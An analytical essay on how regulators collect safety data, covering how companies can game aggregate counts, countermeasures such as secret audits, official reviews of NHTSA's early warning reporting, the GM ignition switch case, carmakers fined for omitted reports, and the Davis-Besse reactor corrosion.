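Less frequent reporting can sometimes strengthen incentives. In *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991) study partners who see only imperfect signs of each other's effort. They show that releasing those signs in blocks can support more cooperation than releasing each one immediately. One reason is that a single bad sign is weak evidence of poor effort, so partners who react to each one often punish each other by mistake.

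Suppose a careful company has a failure in 10% of months and a careless one in 20%. A regulator that punishes every failure will punish the careless company twice as often as the careful one. If it waits a year and punishes only companies with failures in four or more months, it will punish the careful company in about 2.6% of years and the careless one in about 20.5%, eight times as often. Waiting also stops a company from relaxing partway through the year, as it could in the twelfth month if it knew its first eleven were clean and one more failure would not bring a penalty.

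This second advantage mostly disappears in safety reporting, because the company sees its own failures before the regulator does. The first doesn't require late data, because a regulator can receive records every day and still decide on penalties once a year. Delay does little harm in a partnership where news is used only to reward or punish, but a defective brake keeps endangering drivers until somebody acts. Kaplow and Shavell similarly note that early notice of a toxic spill can limit the damage. The theory supports not punishing companies for every bad month, but it gives little reason to leave the regulator uninformed.

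### Seven ways to improve a total

The examples in this table are invented. Several of the methods involve no false statement, and whether they are lawful depends on how much discretion the rule gives the company.

| Method | Example | Lawful? | Possible under an event duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the definition | Of 100 brake complaints, the maker counts only the 60 in which the car failed to stop | Yes, if the rule leaves the term open | Yes, by reading the trigger narrowly |
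| Reclassify | The maker files 40 of 100 brake complaints under "electrical", so the brake count is 60 | Yes in arguable cases; no if staff know the label is wrong | Partly; the description still reaches the regulator |
| Shift timing | A cell with an alarm line of 40 gets 45 claims, then 25; the maker enters six late and reports 39 and 31 | Only if the rule lets the maker choose the date | Yes, by putting off the decision that an event is reportable |
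| Add easy exposure | A fleet has 20 faults in 10 million city miles; adding 10 million motorway miles with two faults cuts the rate from 2 to 1.1 per million | Yes | No; the number of reports rises from 20 to 22 |
| Split events below a threshold | One failure does $2,700 of damage; the maker records three $900 claims to stay under a $1,000 threshold | Usually no; yes if the rule treats each invoice as a claim | Yes, if the trigger has a threshold |
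| Avoid creating records | Staff settle 30 of 100 complaints by phone without opening a file, so the count is 70 | Yes, unless a law requires a record | Yes |
| Not file | Quarterly counts are 100, 100, 180 and 100; the maker omits the third, so the year shows 300 instead of 480 | No, where filing is compulsory | Yes, and it is harder to notice |

A duty to report each event fully blocks only the exposure method, and even that method works again if somebody uses the reports to calculate a rate. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) examines financial institutions that send individual warnings about suspected crime, and identifies incentives to under-report, delay and add noise. A carmaker could add noise by hiding five reports of serious brake failures among 500 trivial ones. Missing filings, however, are easier to spot in a periodic system because the regulator knows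 when each one is due.

The main advantage of event reports is that readers can check a company's labels against its narratives after it files. If a company labels an event "electrical" but the narrative mentions a sinking pedal, a reader can spot the contradiction, which wouldn't be visible in a count. But requiring a report for each event can make some gaming more attractive, because each admission may start a deadline and draw an investigator's attention. A company might willingly include a near miss in a total of 100 but argue for weeks that it doesn't meet the trigger for a separate report.

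### Matching countermeasures to methods

Fixed definitions deal with the first method and, if they are detailed enough, with several others. A rule can state that a complaint belongs to the quarter in which the company received it, and that all damage from one failure is one event. The choice of definition can change a total considerably. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a strategy of drawing five estimates of the same quantity, each with a standard deviation of four percentage points, and reporting the most flattering. That would add about 4.7 points on average, although no single estimate is biased.

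Precise rules also show companies exactly where the limit is. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulates firms that adapt to regulation and finds gaming at the boundary under fixed rules, whether precise or ambiguous, so making rules vague does not solve the problem. Combining changing rules with randomised attention and checks on outcomes reduced this gaming in the simulation. However, changing a definition breaks the series of past counts that an analyst needs to set an alarm line.

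Automatic logging helps prevent missing records and late entries. If a car stores each sudden loss of brake pressure with a time stamp, the service desk doesn't decide whether the event is recorded. But automatic logging can't capture what no sensor detects, such as a customer's complaint at the counter, and a company that controls the software can still set the threshold for logging an event.

Audits can find misclassified, postponed and omitted cases if the company doesn't know which rounds will be audited. Burnat and Davidson tested a strategy of reporting honestly in the rounds that the auditor would check and exaggerating in the rest. The auditor found discrepancies when the dates were secret, but none when the company knew the schedule, even if the dates had been chosen at random. With four secret audits in twelve rounds, a company that misreports in three rounds has about a 25% chance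 that none of those three is audited, and a company that misreports in six has a 3% chance of avoiding detection in this way.

Companies can also exaggerate more without being caught when the sample is small. If a company reports a rate of 40% from 1,000 cases, an auditor who allows for ordinary sampling error will accept a gap of about three points. With 100 cases the allowance is nearly ten points, so a five-point exaggeration passes. Burnat and Davidson propose flagging any report that rests on too few cases. They chose the strategies in advance, so their results show which tricks a check can catch but not how often companies try them.

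Record retention matters because auditors need something to examine. A retention rule stops a company from discarding the 40 complaints it moved out of the brake category, but it doesn't make anyone write down a complaint in the first place, and may even discourage them from doing so. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which covers insurance for AI agents, warns that fear of liability leads firms to suppress the findings of their own investigations, and reports evidence of this in cyber insurance. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that incident reporting may work better when combined with safe harbours, meaning legal protection for those who report. Unlike a retention rule, such protection addresses the motive for avoiding records.

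Penalties, such as those NHTSA has imposed on carmakers for missing reports, deter false entries and failures to file, but they don't deter choices that the rules allow. Easy exposure, meaning miles driven where faults are less likely, is the hardest of these to prevent because a company can report every mile and fault accurately, leaving an auditor nothing to correct. Separate totals by type of road, or records of where each fault occurred, would reveal it.

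## What official reviews found about vehicle early warning data

NHTSA has collected quarterly counts from the motor industry since 2003, long enough for reviewers to judge whether totals help a regulator find defects. Federal auditors examined the system in 2015, and NHTSA studied it for Congress in 2023. Both reported that investigators got little from the counts. The auditors said this was because NHTSA neither checked the data nor properly tested its methods of analysis, while NHTSA concluded that most of the counts were the wrong kind of data to collect. Neither review measured how many defects the counts had revealed or missed.

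### What companies file

Congress passed the TREAD Act, the legal basis for early warning reporting, in 2000, after Firestone tyres lost their treads and caused fatal crashes, many of them in Ford Explorers. The Act required NHTSA to collect data on claims of death and serious injury, but the only totals it required were for property damage. It also let the agency decide what other data might help it identify defects, as NHTSA explains in its 2023 study. NHTSA used that discretion in its 2002 rule to require counts of warranty claims, consumer complaints and field reports. It could drop those three counts by changing the rule, but the Act would still oblige it to require property damage totals, at least on request.

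Companies must file full quarterly reports if they make, import or sell at least 5,000 light vehicles, heavier trucks, motorcycles or trailers a year. The threshold is 500 for emergency vehicles, 100 for buses and 15,000 for tyres of a single line, and every maker of child seats must file. Smaller companies and most parts suppliers report only claims about deaths. About 273 manufacturers a year submit information under the wider regulation, which also covers foreign recalls and service bulletins, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2025).

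Of the 25 categories for light vehicles, 23 are parts or systems, such as steering, seat belts and the electrical system. The other two, fire and rollover, are events. In 2013 NHTSA added categories for newer technology, namely stability control, forward collision avoidance, lane departure prevention and backover prevention, and split the service brake category in two.

Manufacturers send NHTSA a count of all field reports, but they send copies only of those that did not come from dealers and are not product evaluation reports. They report claims of death or injury as individual records, which give the date, the place, the vehicle's identification number, the number of people hurt and the component that the claimant blames. These records do not describe what went wrong, so to find out, NHTSA has to write to the manufacturer for the claim, the police report and the data from the vehicle's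 crash recorder. In 2021 it did so for every fatal incident but for only 18% of those with injuries alone.

Most of the counts are confidential, but the public can search some other data online. In comments on NHTSA's notice, Eric Hein, who campaigns for guards that stop cars sliding under trailers, pointed out that a company making about 15,000 trailers a year was missing from the online data. NHTSA confirmed that the company had failed to file its production figures and counts for several quarters. A regulator can easily spot a missing periodic report only if it knows which companies should be filing.

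NHTSA's documents give different deadlines for quarterly reports. Section 579.28, as NHTSA corrected it, currently gives companies 60 days from the end of the quarter. NHTSA doubled the limit from 30 days in 2004, but the 2023 study still gives 30 days for death and injury claims. Copies of field reports are due 15 days after everything else. In practice, NHTSA allows a few days more. Its 2026 calendar set 2 December as the deadline for counts from July to September, and 16 December for copies of field reports.

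### How NHTSA screens the data

*Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) is an audit by the inspector general of the Department of Transportation (DOT), NHTSA's parent department. According to the audit, NHTSA analysed the data it received by running four statistical tests on the totals and using a text filter to sort the copies of field reports.

One of the four, the Crow-AMSAA test, looks for a rising trend. It assumes that the expected number of failures up to time t is

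N(t) = λt^β

where λ sets the overall level and β the trend. If β is 1, failures arrive at a steady rate. If β is 1.3, doubling the time multiplies the total by about 2.5 instead of 2, so the failures are becoming more frequent.

Another test uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a combination of counts is. Complaints and warranty claims normally rise and fall together. Suppose their correlation is 0.8. A vehicle model that is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 1.6, which is unremarkable. A model that is 1.5 standard deviations above average on complaints and 1.5 below on warranty claims has a distance of 4.7, although neither count is extreme by itself. A part that tends to fail just after the warranty runs out could produce that pattern.

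Staff can find out what explains a high score only by requesting documents from the manufacturer, which they rarely did. They averaged 23 requests a year from 2006 to 2009 and four a year from 2010 to 2014, and they attributed the drop to their workload. Screening thousands of reporting cells would produce many alarms by chance alone, and four requests a year could have followed up only a tiny share of them.

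NHTSA reorganised its defects office in 2016 and now uses a risk matrix, which combines a hazard's severity with its frequency, to decide what to investigate. The frequency is the number of related incidents divided by the number of affected vehicles, and incidents are related only if the same component failed in the same way. Suppose the 400 reports of squealing brakes and 20 of sinking pedals from the earlier example concern a model with 200,000 cars on the road. The frequency of sinking pedals is then 10 per 100,000 cars. An analyst with only the total could calculate a rate of 210 per 100,000 for all brake complaints, but could not judge their severity.

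Reviewers therefore work from individual records. NHTSA lists consumer complaints, field reports, and death and injury incidents among the sources for the matrix, but not the quarterly counts.

### Unchecked data and untested methods

The Secretary of Transportation asked for the 2015 audit after General Motors recalled millions of cars for faulty ignition switches, a defect that NHTSA had not identified. The DOT Office of Inspector General found problems with the counts that arose before NHTSA analyzed them. The rule then had 24 categories to cover an average vehicle, which may have more than 15,000 components. NHTSA staff said that a manufacturer could report a fault in a seat-mounted air bag under air bags, seats or the electrical system. When companies asked which category to use, NHTSA's practice was to let them decide. Heads of NHTSA's investigative divisions told the auditors that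 these inconsistencies left the counts of little use.

NHTSA did not check the figures that manufacturers submitted. It had the power to inspect their records but had never used it for this purpose, and the head of the defects office said that the agency relied on an "honor system". Staff told the auditors that companies routinely miscategorized incidents, and that some wrote "strange odor" in field reports to avoid the word "fire". One manufacturer left out about 1,700 claims of death and injury. NHTSA had asked it about inconsistencies in late 2011 or early 2012, but took no enforcement action until the company reported the omission itself in October 2014. A maker of recreational vehicles filed no early warning data for about ten years, and NHTSA had known this since 2004.

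More basically, NHTSA had not consistently worked out a base case for its statistical tests, meaning the scores that each test would produce if there were no defects. Without one, an analyst cannot tell whether chance would give a model a score of 4.7 once a quarter or once a decade. The auditors, who consulted outside statisticians, concluded that NHTSA could not tell significant outliers from random variation. NHTSA had checked only one of the tests on data held back for testing, and only when it introduced that test. One test gave different results when staff ran it again on the same data, which its developer said should not happen. The staff who interpreted the scores told the auditors that they had no training in statistics.

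An outside review in 2008 by the Volpe Center, a research body within the department, might have caught these problems. But the center could not tell whether the tests worked, because NHTSA had limited the review to spare itself and manufacturers the work of supplying information.

It is therefore hard to tell from the audit whether the counts were uninformative or NHTSA analysed them badly. A well-designed test on checked data might have done better, though broad categories would still have hidden many defects. Four of the eight advanced defect screeners said they were less likely to use early warning data because it arrived late, and two said it added no significant detail.

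The audit also found problems with the use of individual records. These had information that aggregate counts lacked, but NHTSA often failed to use it. The agency received nearly 78,000 consumer complaints in 2014, and a single employee did the first screening, reading about 330 per working day while spending roughly half the day on other duties. The screener passed on about 10% of them, and estimated that half to three-quarters of complaints named the wrong part and a quarter gave too little information to judge whether there was a safety problem. Some field reports went unread for months or years because manufacturers had sent them in a file format that the text filter could not process.

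The auditors made 17 recommendations, including a check on how manufacturers assign categories, a way to tell which test scores are significant, and regular outside reviews of the tests. The last of the recommendations closed in October 2024, more than nine years after the auditors made them.

### NHTSA's verdict on its own data

The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 gave NHTSA 18 months to evaluate early warning data and recommend improvements. The agency reviewed the rule's history and earlier assessments of it, and considered which changes would suit the risk matrix and modern text-sorting software. It had also been meeting manufacturers and industry groups since 2016. NHTSA concluded from those discussions that records of individual incidents were the most likely to reveal early signs of a defect, and that counts gave the least benefit while adding significantly to the burden.

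NHTSA's ranking of specific filings is less one-sided. It rated copies of non-dealer field reports, death and injury claims, property damage claims, foreign recalls and manufacturers' bulletins among the most effective, and counts of complaints and of field reports as the least effective. But manufacturers also report property damage claims as counts, so at least one kind of count ranked highly. NHTSA did not explain the difference. Property damage claims may be a better sign of danger than complaints because they usually follow a fire or crash.

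Most of the faults NHTSA identified in the counts can be corrected without abandoning counts. One is that categories such as "electrical" are too broad for an outlier to point to any particular failure. Another is that companies' model names in production data do not always match those in complaint and field-report databases, which makes failure rates difficult to calculate.

Repair campaigns cause a third problem. A manufacturer that discovers a fault may offer every owner a free repair and record each repair as a warranty claim. If 50,000 owners accept, the claim count for that part rises by 50,000 while the company is fixing the fault. NHTSA found that such campaigns frequently trigger its outlier test and may hide real trends.

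The agency proposed to correct all three by narrowing the categories, tying production figures to vehicle identification numbers, and excluding repair campaigns from warranty counts. Its complaint about delay was more about the filing schedule than about aggregate reporting. It noted that quarterly filing can delay copies of individual field reports by as much as 90 days.

The study's 24 proposals would nevertheless replace most counts with batched event reports. They would also extend coverage from vehicles up to ten years old to vehicles up to fifteen, because recalls of older vehicles have become more common. The table lists the main changes for vehicle makers.

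| Information | Current form | NHTSA's 2023 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty claims | Quarterly count | Quarterly count, without repair campaigns |
| Consumer complaints to the maker | Quarterly count | Count on request |
| Property damage claims | Quarterly count | Individual records, monthly |
| Dealer field reports | Quarterly count | Individual records, monthly |
| Other field reports | Quarterly count, plus copies of most | Individual records in a standard electronic format, monthly |
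| Death and injury claims | Individual records, quarterly | Fuller individual records, monthly |
| Internal safety evaluations | None | List every two months |

Complaints are the exception, because NHTSA would no longer receive regular counts of the complaints that drivers make to manufacturers and did not propose to collect the complaints themselves. It had most obviously lacked this information in the infant seat case of 1996. NHTSA could still ask for a count, but it would first need a reason.

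Manufacturers would still report warranty claims as counts, although NHTSA said it would study whether to collect individual claims. By NHTSA's figures, field reports, property damage claims and complaints made directly to the agency accounted for only 9.8% of the reports it tallied for 2021. The rest were warranty claims and complaints to manufacturers. Even after the change, the agency would have individual records for less than a tenth of the material that companies can search for defects.

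NHTSA gave no detection rates for any of these sources. It did not report how many recalls began with an outlier in the counts, how many outliers were false alarms, or how far ahead of a recall the counts started to rise. It left to future work which sources most often provide the first signal of a defect. Its ranking is a professional judgement that deserves some weight because it agrees with what investigators had told the auditors eight years earlier. But investigators who seldom followed up the counts had little basis for judging what they might have found.

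### More records for a slow office

The case for detailed, frequent records assumes that somebody will act on them promptly. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), published three weeks after NHTSA's study, examined 35 investigations from 2018, 2019 and 2021 and found that NHTSA had missed its own time targets in 33 of them. Preliminary evaluations in the 2018–2019 sample had been open for an average of 617 days, against a target of 120, and some were still open. The average for 2021 was 296 days.

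By comparison, monthly reports due in 30 days would reach NHTSA about two months sooner, on average, than quarterly reports due in 60. Earlier reports would still be useful because many defects never reach a formal investigation. Manufacturers carried out 966 recalls in 2019, while NHTSA opened only 88 investigations, often because companies agreed to a recall after talking to the agency. Those talks could happen sooner with earlier data, even if formal investigations remained slow.

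The auditors also found that 41% of the records they examined, including allegations of fires and fuel leaks, had no priority score. The risk matrix was supposed to use individual records, but NHTSA had not completed it for many suspected defects. The defects office grew from 54 staff in 2016 to 88 in 2021, but the number of investigations hardly changed. NHTSA expects its proposals to more than double the volume of death, injury and property damage records. Without better software or more reviewers, it could be unable to read them all.

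### A list of what companies are already investigating

Companies usually notice a problem before the regulator does, so NHTSA proposed that certain manufacturers send it a safety evaluations list every two months. The list would describe each possible defect that they were considering for a recall or other action. On the sample form, the company states which models are affected, how the part might fail and what could happen if it did. The company also states when and how it learned of the problem, what it believes the cause is and what it is doing about it.

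The list would be more like a batch of case files than a count, and it would draw on warranty claims and complaints that NHTSA never sees individually. A company that had linked 30 warranty repairs to cracks in the same brake pipe would report the cracks, whereas its quarterly count would show only 30 more brake claims.

In 2001, NHTSA considered requiring manufacturers to report their internal investigations but decided against it. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, manufacturers had objected that nobody could say exactly when an investigation begins, and that a duty to report investigations might discourage companies from starting them. In late 2020, NHTSA included a reporting requirement in settlements with Hyundai, Kia and Daimler Trucks, which it had accused of breaking safety law. Each company agreed to send a monthly list of internal investigations in a form it would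 work out with the agency.

Auto Innovators argues that such individual arrangements cannot become a general rule. A concern may begin with a factory inspection, a supplier's faulty batch or a driver's complaint, and an engineer may dismiss it within minutes or find out months later that it is serious. Two companies with the same defect could therefore list it at quite different times without either breaking the rule. The sample form has 21 fields, and a company may be unable to fill in many of them when it first looks into a problem.

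These objections show that the trigger needs careful drafting, but they don't rule one out. For example, NHTSA could require a company to list any problem that it has assigned to an engineer or passed to a safety committee. The risk of discouraging investigations is harder to remove, because a company that avoids opening a file would have nothing to list. Warranty counts could offer a partial check. If claims for one part had doubled and the maker's list did not mention that part, NHTSA could ask the maker why.

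### The industry's objections

The carmakers' association has opposed both the counts and most of NHTSA's proposed replacements. In a February letter, Auto Innovators (2024) said that the 24 proposals would require companies to submit millions of additional documents and to keep updating old reports indefinitely. It argued that early warning should mean raw reports from the field, analysed by NHTSA's own experts, but that the agency was asking manufacturers to do the analysis in a standard format that they did not find useful themselves. The association thought the annual cost would probably exceed $100 million and asked NHTSA to publish a proper estimate before proposing a rule.

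NHTSA's study contains no such estimate, so the request was reasonable. The association's warning that more data can hide the useful part also fits the auditors' account of an office that could not read the data it already had. The warning is a weaker argument against individual records in general, because software can sort records that have descriptions but cannot do the same with a total.

A year later, in comments on NHTSA's plan to renew the existing collection, Auto Innovators (2025) asked the agency to remove all the counts, including warranty claims. It wrote that companies define and process their data too differently for the figures to be usable in any robust statistical comparison. This is a serious objection to comparing one manufacturer with another, but it matters less when NHTSA compares a manufacturer's current figures with that manufacturer's past ones, provided the company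 has not changed its methods.

NHTSA had proposed to keep the warranty counts and had rated property damage claims among its most effective data, yet Auto Innovators also claimed in the letter that the agency agreed the counts had no practical use. In 2025 the association said that counts imposed the highest burden of any filing. But in the appendix to its 2024 letter, it had said that dropping complaint counts would save most manufacturers little, because the systems that produce them had been running for years.

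NHTSA estimates that the work under the whole regulation takes 51,327 hours a year, or about 188 hours per manufacturer, which supports the earlier statement. That is less than the nuclear regulator's estimate for one reactor's performance indicators in a single quarter. The average hides the difference between a global carmaker and a small trailer company, and it leaves out what companies originally spent on their systems. Still, if the systems already exist, ending the counts would probably bring only modest savings.

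If NHTSA accepted both of the association's positions, it would lose the counts without gaining the records meant to replace them. It would still receive death and injury claims, copies of non-dealer field reports, foreign recalls, manufacturers' bulletins and complaints from the public. But it would get no regular figures on warranty claims, property damage claims or drivers' complaints to manufacturers, and would have to ask a company for them.

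### Where the rule stands

NHTSA said in 2023 that it expected to propose its changes through formal rulemaking. In September 2024, Auto Innovators' *Supplemental Letter Submitted to NHTSA on EWR* still described the proposed rule as upcoming. In February 2025, NHTSA asked for approval to continue the existing collection unchanged for three more years.

No proposed rule appears to have followed by late 2026, and manufacturers still have to file all four counts every quarter. NHTSA proposed its last major update to the component categories in *Early Warning Reporting, Foreign Defect Reporting, and Motor Vehicle and Equipment Recall* (2012) and issued the final rule eleven months later, in August 2013. Companies then needed more time to adapt. At that pace, a proposal published now would leave the current counts in place until at least late 2027.

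## What the data showed before known failures

After known failures, investigators went back through the data the regulator had received and could see whether it contained a warning, whether anyone noticed it and whether anyone acted. Their findings allow a rough check on what the official reviews did not measure.

### One fault under several headings

The General Motors ignition switch defect has the fullest record. A weak spring let the key slip out of the "run" position if the driver's knee knocked it or the car hit a bump. The engine then stalled, and the car lost its power steering, power brakes and air bags. GM began recalling Chevrolet Cobalts and related models in February 2014. By June 2015 its compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths and 229 injuries, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General.

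Descriptions of the fault had been reaching NHTSA for more than ten years, under a variety of headings.

| What NHTSA received | When | Category |
|---|---|---|
| A driver's complaint that a Saturn Ion's engine stopped three times when a knee hit the keys | September 2003 | "Unknown or other" and headlight switches, chosen by NHTSA's contractors |
| A GM employee's report that a Cobalt stalled on a highway when a knee hit the key holder | March 2005 | Engine and engine cooling |
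| A GM bulletin about keys turning by accident | February 2007 | Steering |
| A GM employee's report that a Pontiac Solstice switched off while moving | May 2007 | Electrical |
| Papers on a fatal Cobalt crash in which the air bags did not inflate | June 2007 | None of the listed components |

The two employees' reports would have gone into different cells of GM's quarterly counts. Neither would have appeared under air bags, where GM filed some of the crashes caused by the same switch. The cars were also different models. To count all the evidence together, an analyst would have had to pool several models and at least four components, which would also have added thousands of unrelated faults.

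GM's warranty records contained only a small signal of the ignition switch defect. Democratic staff searched about 150,000 records for cars that had stalled after a bump or a knock to the key, and found 133 such claims between June 2003 and June 2012, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *GM Warranty Claims for Ignition Switch Defects on Recalled Vehicles* (2014). The earliest came from the owner of an Ion with 3,474 miles on it, and the dealer's technician had reproduced the fault.

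The highest quarterly count for any one model and model year in the staff's list is eight claims, for the 2006 Ion in the summer of 2007. If GM normally recorded 100 claims a quarter in the relevant cell, eight more would be less than one standard deviation. Reaching the usual alarm line would have taken nearly four times as many. The staff thought their search had probably missed some cases, but they knew which words to look for, which nobody at NHTSA did in 2007.

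NHTSA received these claims only as part of GM's quarterly counts. David Friedman, its acting head, told a hearing in April 2014 that a warranty claim on an air bag might mean only that a warning light had come on. When a member asked whether the 133 claims would have helped, Friedman said he didn't know, because at the time the agency had not connected the switch with the air bags (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *The GM Ignition Switch Recall*, hearing transcript, 2015).

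### The investigation that NHTSA did not open

The air bag failures were easier to see than their cause. In early 2005, NHTSA's screeners noticed complaints from Cobalt and Ion owners that air bags had not inflated in crashes. In March 2007, an early warning analyst independently referred a similar trend in Cobalts for further review. That September, the head of NHTSA's defect screening division proposed an investigation in an email quoted in Safety Research & Strategies' *GM and NHTSA's "Magic Formula"*. The division chief cited the complaints, the early warning referral and NHTSA's own crash investigations, and wrote that comparable cars lacked this pattern. GM had told the agency that it saw no specific problem.

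A panel considered the proposal in November 2007. The presentation listed 29 complaints, four fatal crashes and 14 field reports. The auditors put the number of injuries at 11, while Tim Murphy, who chaired the 2014 hearing, put it at 25. Murphy also said that the presentation noted a spike in warranty claims for Cobalt air bags. If he is right, the quarterly counts had helped draw attention to the problem, even though they could not show its cause.

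The panel rejected the proposal without recording why. Staff later told the auditors that panel members had blamed the failures on drivers not wearing seat belts and on cars leaving the road. An air bag investigator had also argued that the two cars drew such complaints at about the same rate as similar models. Friedman gave Congress much the same explanation, with a chart showing the Cobalt only slightly above average.

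That comparison was a weak reason to stop, because air bags are designed not to deploy in some crashes, and the complaint rate for any model therefore includes cases in which nothing went wrong. Two models can have the same rate even though one has a dangerous switch and the other has owners who misunderstand air bags. Investigators need the details of each crash to tell the two apart.

NHTSA already had some of those details. According to a chronology by the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, GM reported a fatal Cobalt crash in Maryland among its death and injury records for 2005, and NHTSA's early warning staff asked for more information in March 2006. The group found no record of a reply, but the auditors list papers that GM supplied that April, showing that the air bags had not inflated and that the switch had been in the "accessory" position.

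The papers from June 2007 included a Wisconsin state trooper's report on a crash that had killed two teenage girls. The trooper had searched the complaints on NHTSA's public website, found five about Cobalts switching off while moving, and concluded that the position of the key had probably kept the air bags from inflating. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the file that year. Neither recorded the trooper's conclusion, although one noticed the switch position and decided that a long delay between impacts was the more likely reason the air bags had not inflated. A separate crash investigation for NHTSA had identified the switch as a possible cause in April.

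One police officer with access to individual complaints came closer to the answer than the agency did with complaints, counts, field reports and crash investigations. Friedman said in the agency's defence that staff believed an air bag stored enough power to work after the ignition went off, and that GM had not disclosed a change it had made to the switch. Republican staff on the House Energy and Commerce Committee concluded in *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014) that NHTSA had ample information by 2007 and did not understand the air bags it regulated. Both accounts could be true, since a hidden design change makes a defect harder to diagnose but doesn't excuse overlooking a diagnosis already in the file.

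A senior NHTSA official wanted the agency to keep learning about the problem after the panel's decision, but the screener monitoring it left in 2008 and nobody took over. Another screener considered reviving the proposal in 2010 but dropped the idea after finding that the complaint rate was falling. In 2011, NHTSA compared 22 vehicles with possible air bag problems. The Cobalt ranked fifteenth for consumer complaints, but fourth for deaths and second for injuries in the records manufacturers had filed. The rankings seem to have used incident counts instead of rates, so the Cobalt's large sales may partly explain its high positions. Even so, the Cobalt stood out more in the individual records of deaths and injuries than in the complaints.

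GM also had a duty to report the defect itself, but that requirement did not work either. Carmakers must notify NHTSA within five business days of deciding that a defect affects safety, according to Friedman's written testimony to Congress, *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014). GM's engineers examined the stalling in 2004 and 2005 and rejected the fixes as too expensive. By GM's account, nobody there connected the switch with the air bags until December 2013. The company paid a $35 million penalty for the late recall, which the U.S. Department of Transportation listed among fines for 2014.

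The weakness was in the trigger, which depended on the company reaching a conclusion it had reasons to avoid. If the company had been required to report every engine that shut off on the road, it would have filed a report in June 2003, but it would also have filed a great many about empty fuel tanks and flat batteries.

### Companies that left things out

GM's records reached NHTSA under confusing labels. Three other carmakers failed to send many of theirs, including both individual records of deaths and injuries and the quarterly counts, and NHTSA fined them in 2014 and 2015.

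| | Ferrari | Honda | Fiat Chrysler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries omitted | Three fatal incidents | 1,729 claims | Number still under audit at the time of the fine |
| Counts omitted | No compliant quarterly report | Repair campaigns, warranty extensions and some kinds of warranty claim | Some property damage claims, complaints, warranty claims and field reports |
| Period | Mid-2011 to mid-2014 | 2003 to 2014 | From 2003 |
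| Cause given | Loss of its exemption as a small maker | Missing dates, software errors and a narrow reading of the rule | Software errors and brands missing from the system |
| How it came to light | Ferrari's own report and a request from NHTSA | Questions during an air bag investigation, then an audit for Honda | A discrepancy that NHTSA raised in July 2015 |
| Fine | $3.5 million | $70 million | $70 million |

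Ferrari lost its exemption in 2011, when its parent company, Fiat, took control of Chrysler and Ferrari became part of a large group. The change explains the missing counts but not the missing death reports, because even the smallest makers must report deaths that someone blames on a defect. According to The Hill's *Ferrari fined $3.5M for failing to report safety issues*, the company reported the violation itself. NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014) records that Ferrari identified the three fatal incidents in August 2014, in reply to questions NHTSA had sent in July. Ferrari may have admitted the missing reports first and the deaths afterwards. Either way, it had gone twelve quarters without filing properly.

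Honda's omissions were much larger. It reported 1,114 death and injury claims over the eleven years, according to the Americus Times-Recorder's *U.S. regulators hit Honda with record fine of $70 million*, so NHTSA received about 39% of the total. Eight of the missing incidents involved ruptured air bags made by Takata, a supplier whose products were by then under huge recalls, as Nawaguna (2015) reported for Reuters. NHTSA had queried Honda's early warning filings years earlier, after staff noticed that they did not match the deaths and injuries Honda had reported in connection with an air bag recall.

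Staff could notice Honda's under-reporting because both sets of records described particular incidents. Honda had been reporting about 25 death and injury claims a quarter when the true figure was about 65. The lower total alone would not have looked wrong to NHTSA, because Honda had under-reported since the system began and there was no earlier, accurate figure to compare it with.

Faulty software played a smaller part in Honda's missing counts. In the settlement with NHTSA, the *Consent Order*, Honda admitted leaving out warranty claims that involved goodwill, outside service contracts or used cars it had certified. Carmakers often pay for goodwill repairs after a warranty has run out, so these claims could have revealed parts that wore out too early. Honda had also left out repair campaigns, which NHTSA now wants to exclude from warranty counts because they set off false alarms. Omitting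 them was wrong at the time, but it may have made Honda's figures easier to interpret.

NHTSA fined Honda $35 million for the missing reports of deaths and injuries and another $35 million for the missing counts. Each fine was the most the law allowed for a series of violations, so the equal amounts do not show that the agency found the two kinds of data equally useful. *Honda EWR Reporting* (2016), NHTSA's summary when it closed the case in April 2016, did not name any defect that the restored records had revealed.

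Fiat Chrysler's failures also went back to the start of early warning reporting. In NHTSA's *Amendment to July 24, 2015 Consent Order* (2015), the company admitted that its software had failed to recognise reportable information, including updates to incidents already on file. It had 180 days to supply the missing reports of deaths and injuries and 240 days to supply the counts and field reports. The Los Angeles Times' *Fiat Chrysler to pay $70 million fine to U.S. government* (2015) reported that the company was confident it had dealt with every safety issue despite the gaps. It may have been right, since a company can act on its own records without reporting them, but the regulator could not check this without the missing records.

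Honda and Fiat Chrysler both blamed errors, and Fox Business' *Fiat Chrysler Slapped with $70 Million Fine* reported that Fiat Chrysler had not withheld information on purpose. Honda's reading of the rule is harder to call an accident, because it had decided that a "notice" of a death or injury did not include certain documents from third parties, which lowered its total.

Two senators responded to the Fiat Chrysler case by calling for higher maximum fines, and a law passed that month raised the limit to $105 million. The new limit is about half the fine needed to make honesty the cheaper choice in the earlier example of a $50 million recall.

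Event reports can also omit the most important facts. In 2024 the self-driving car company Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its reports on a 2023 crash in San Francisco. Cruise had reported the crash but not that its car had then dragged a pedestrian. An aggregate total would still have been correct, because there had been one crash. Officials found the omission because they had a specific incident to compare with the video.

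### Good figures at dangerous plants

At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, the scheduled indicators were satisfactory while the reactor was corroding. In March 2002, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining, less than half an inch thick, held back the pressurised cooling water. If it had burst, the reactor would have started losing coolant.

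The plant's performance indicators had been in the NRC's best band, because corrosion under a crust of boric acid causes no unplanned shutdown or safety system failure until the metal gives way. Leakage, the indicator closest to the problem, had risen but stayed far below the level that would have required a shutdown.

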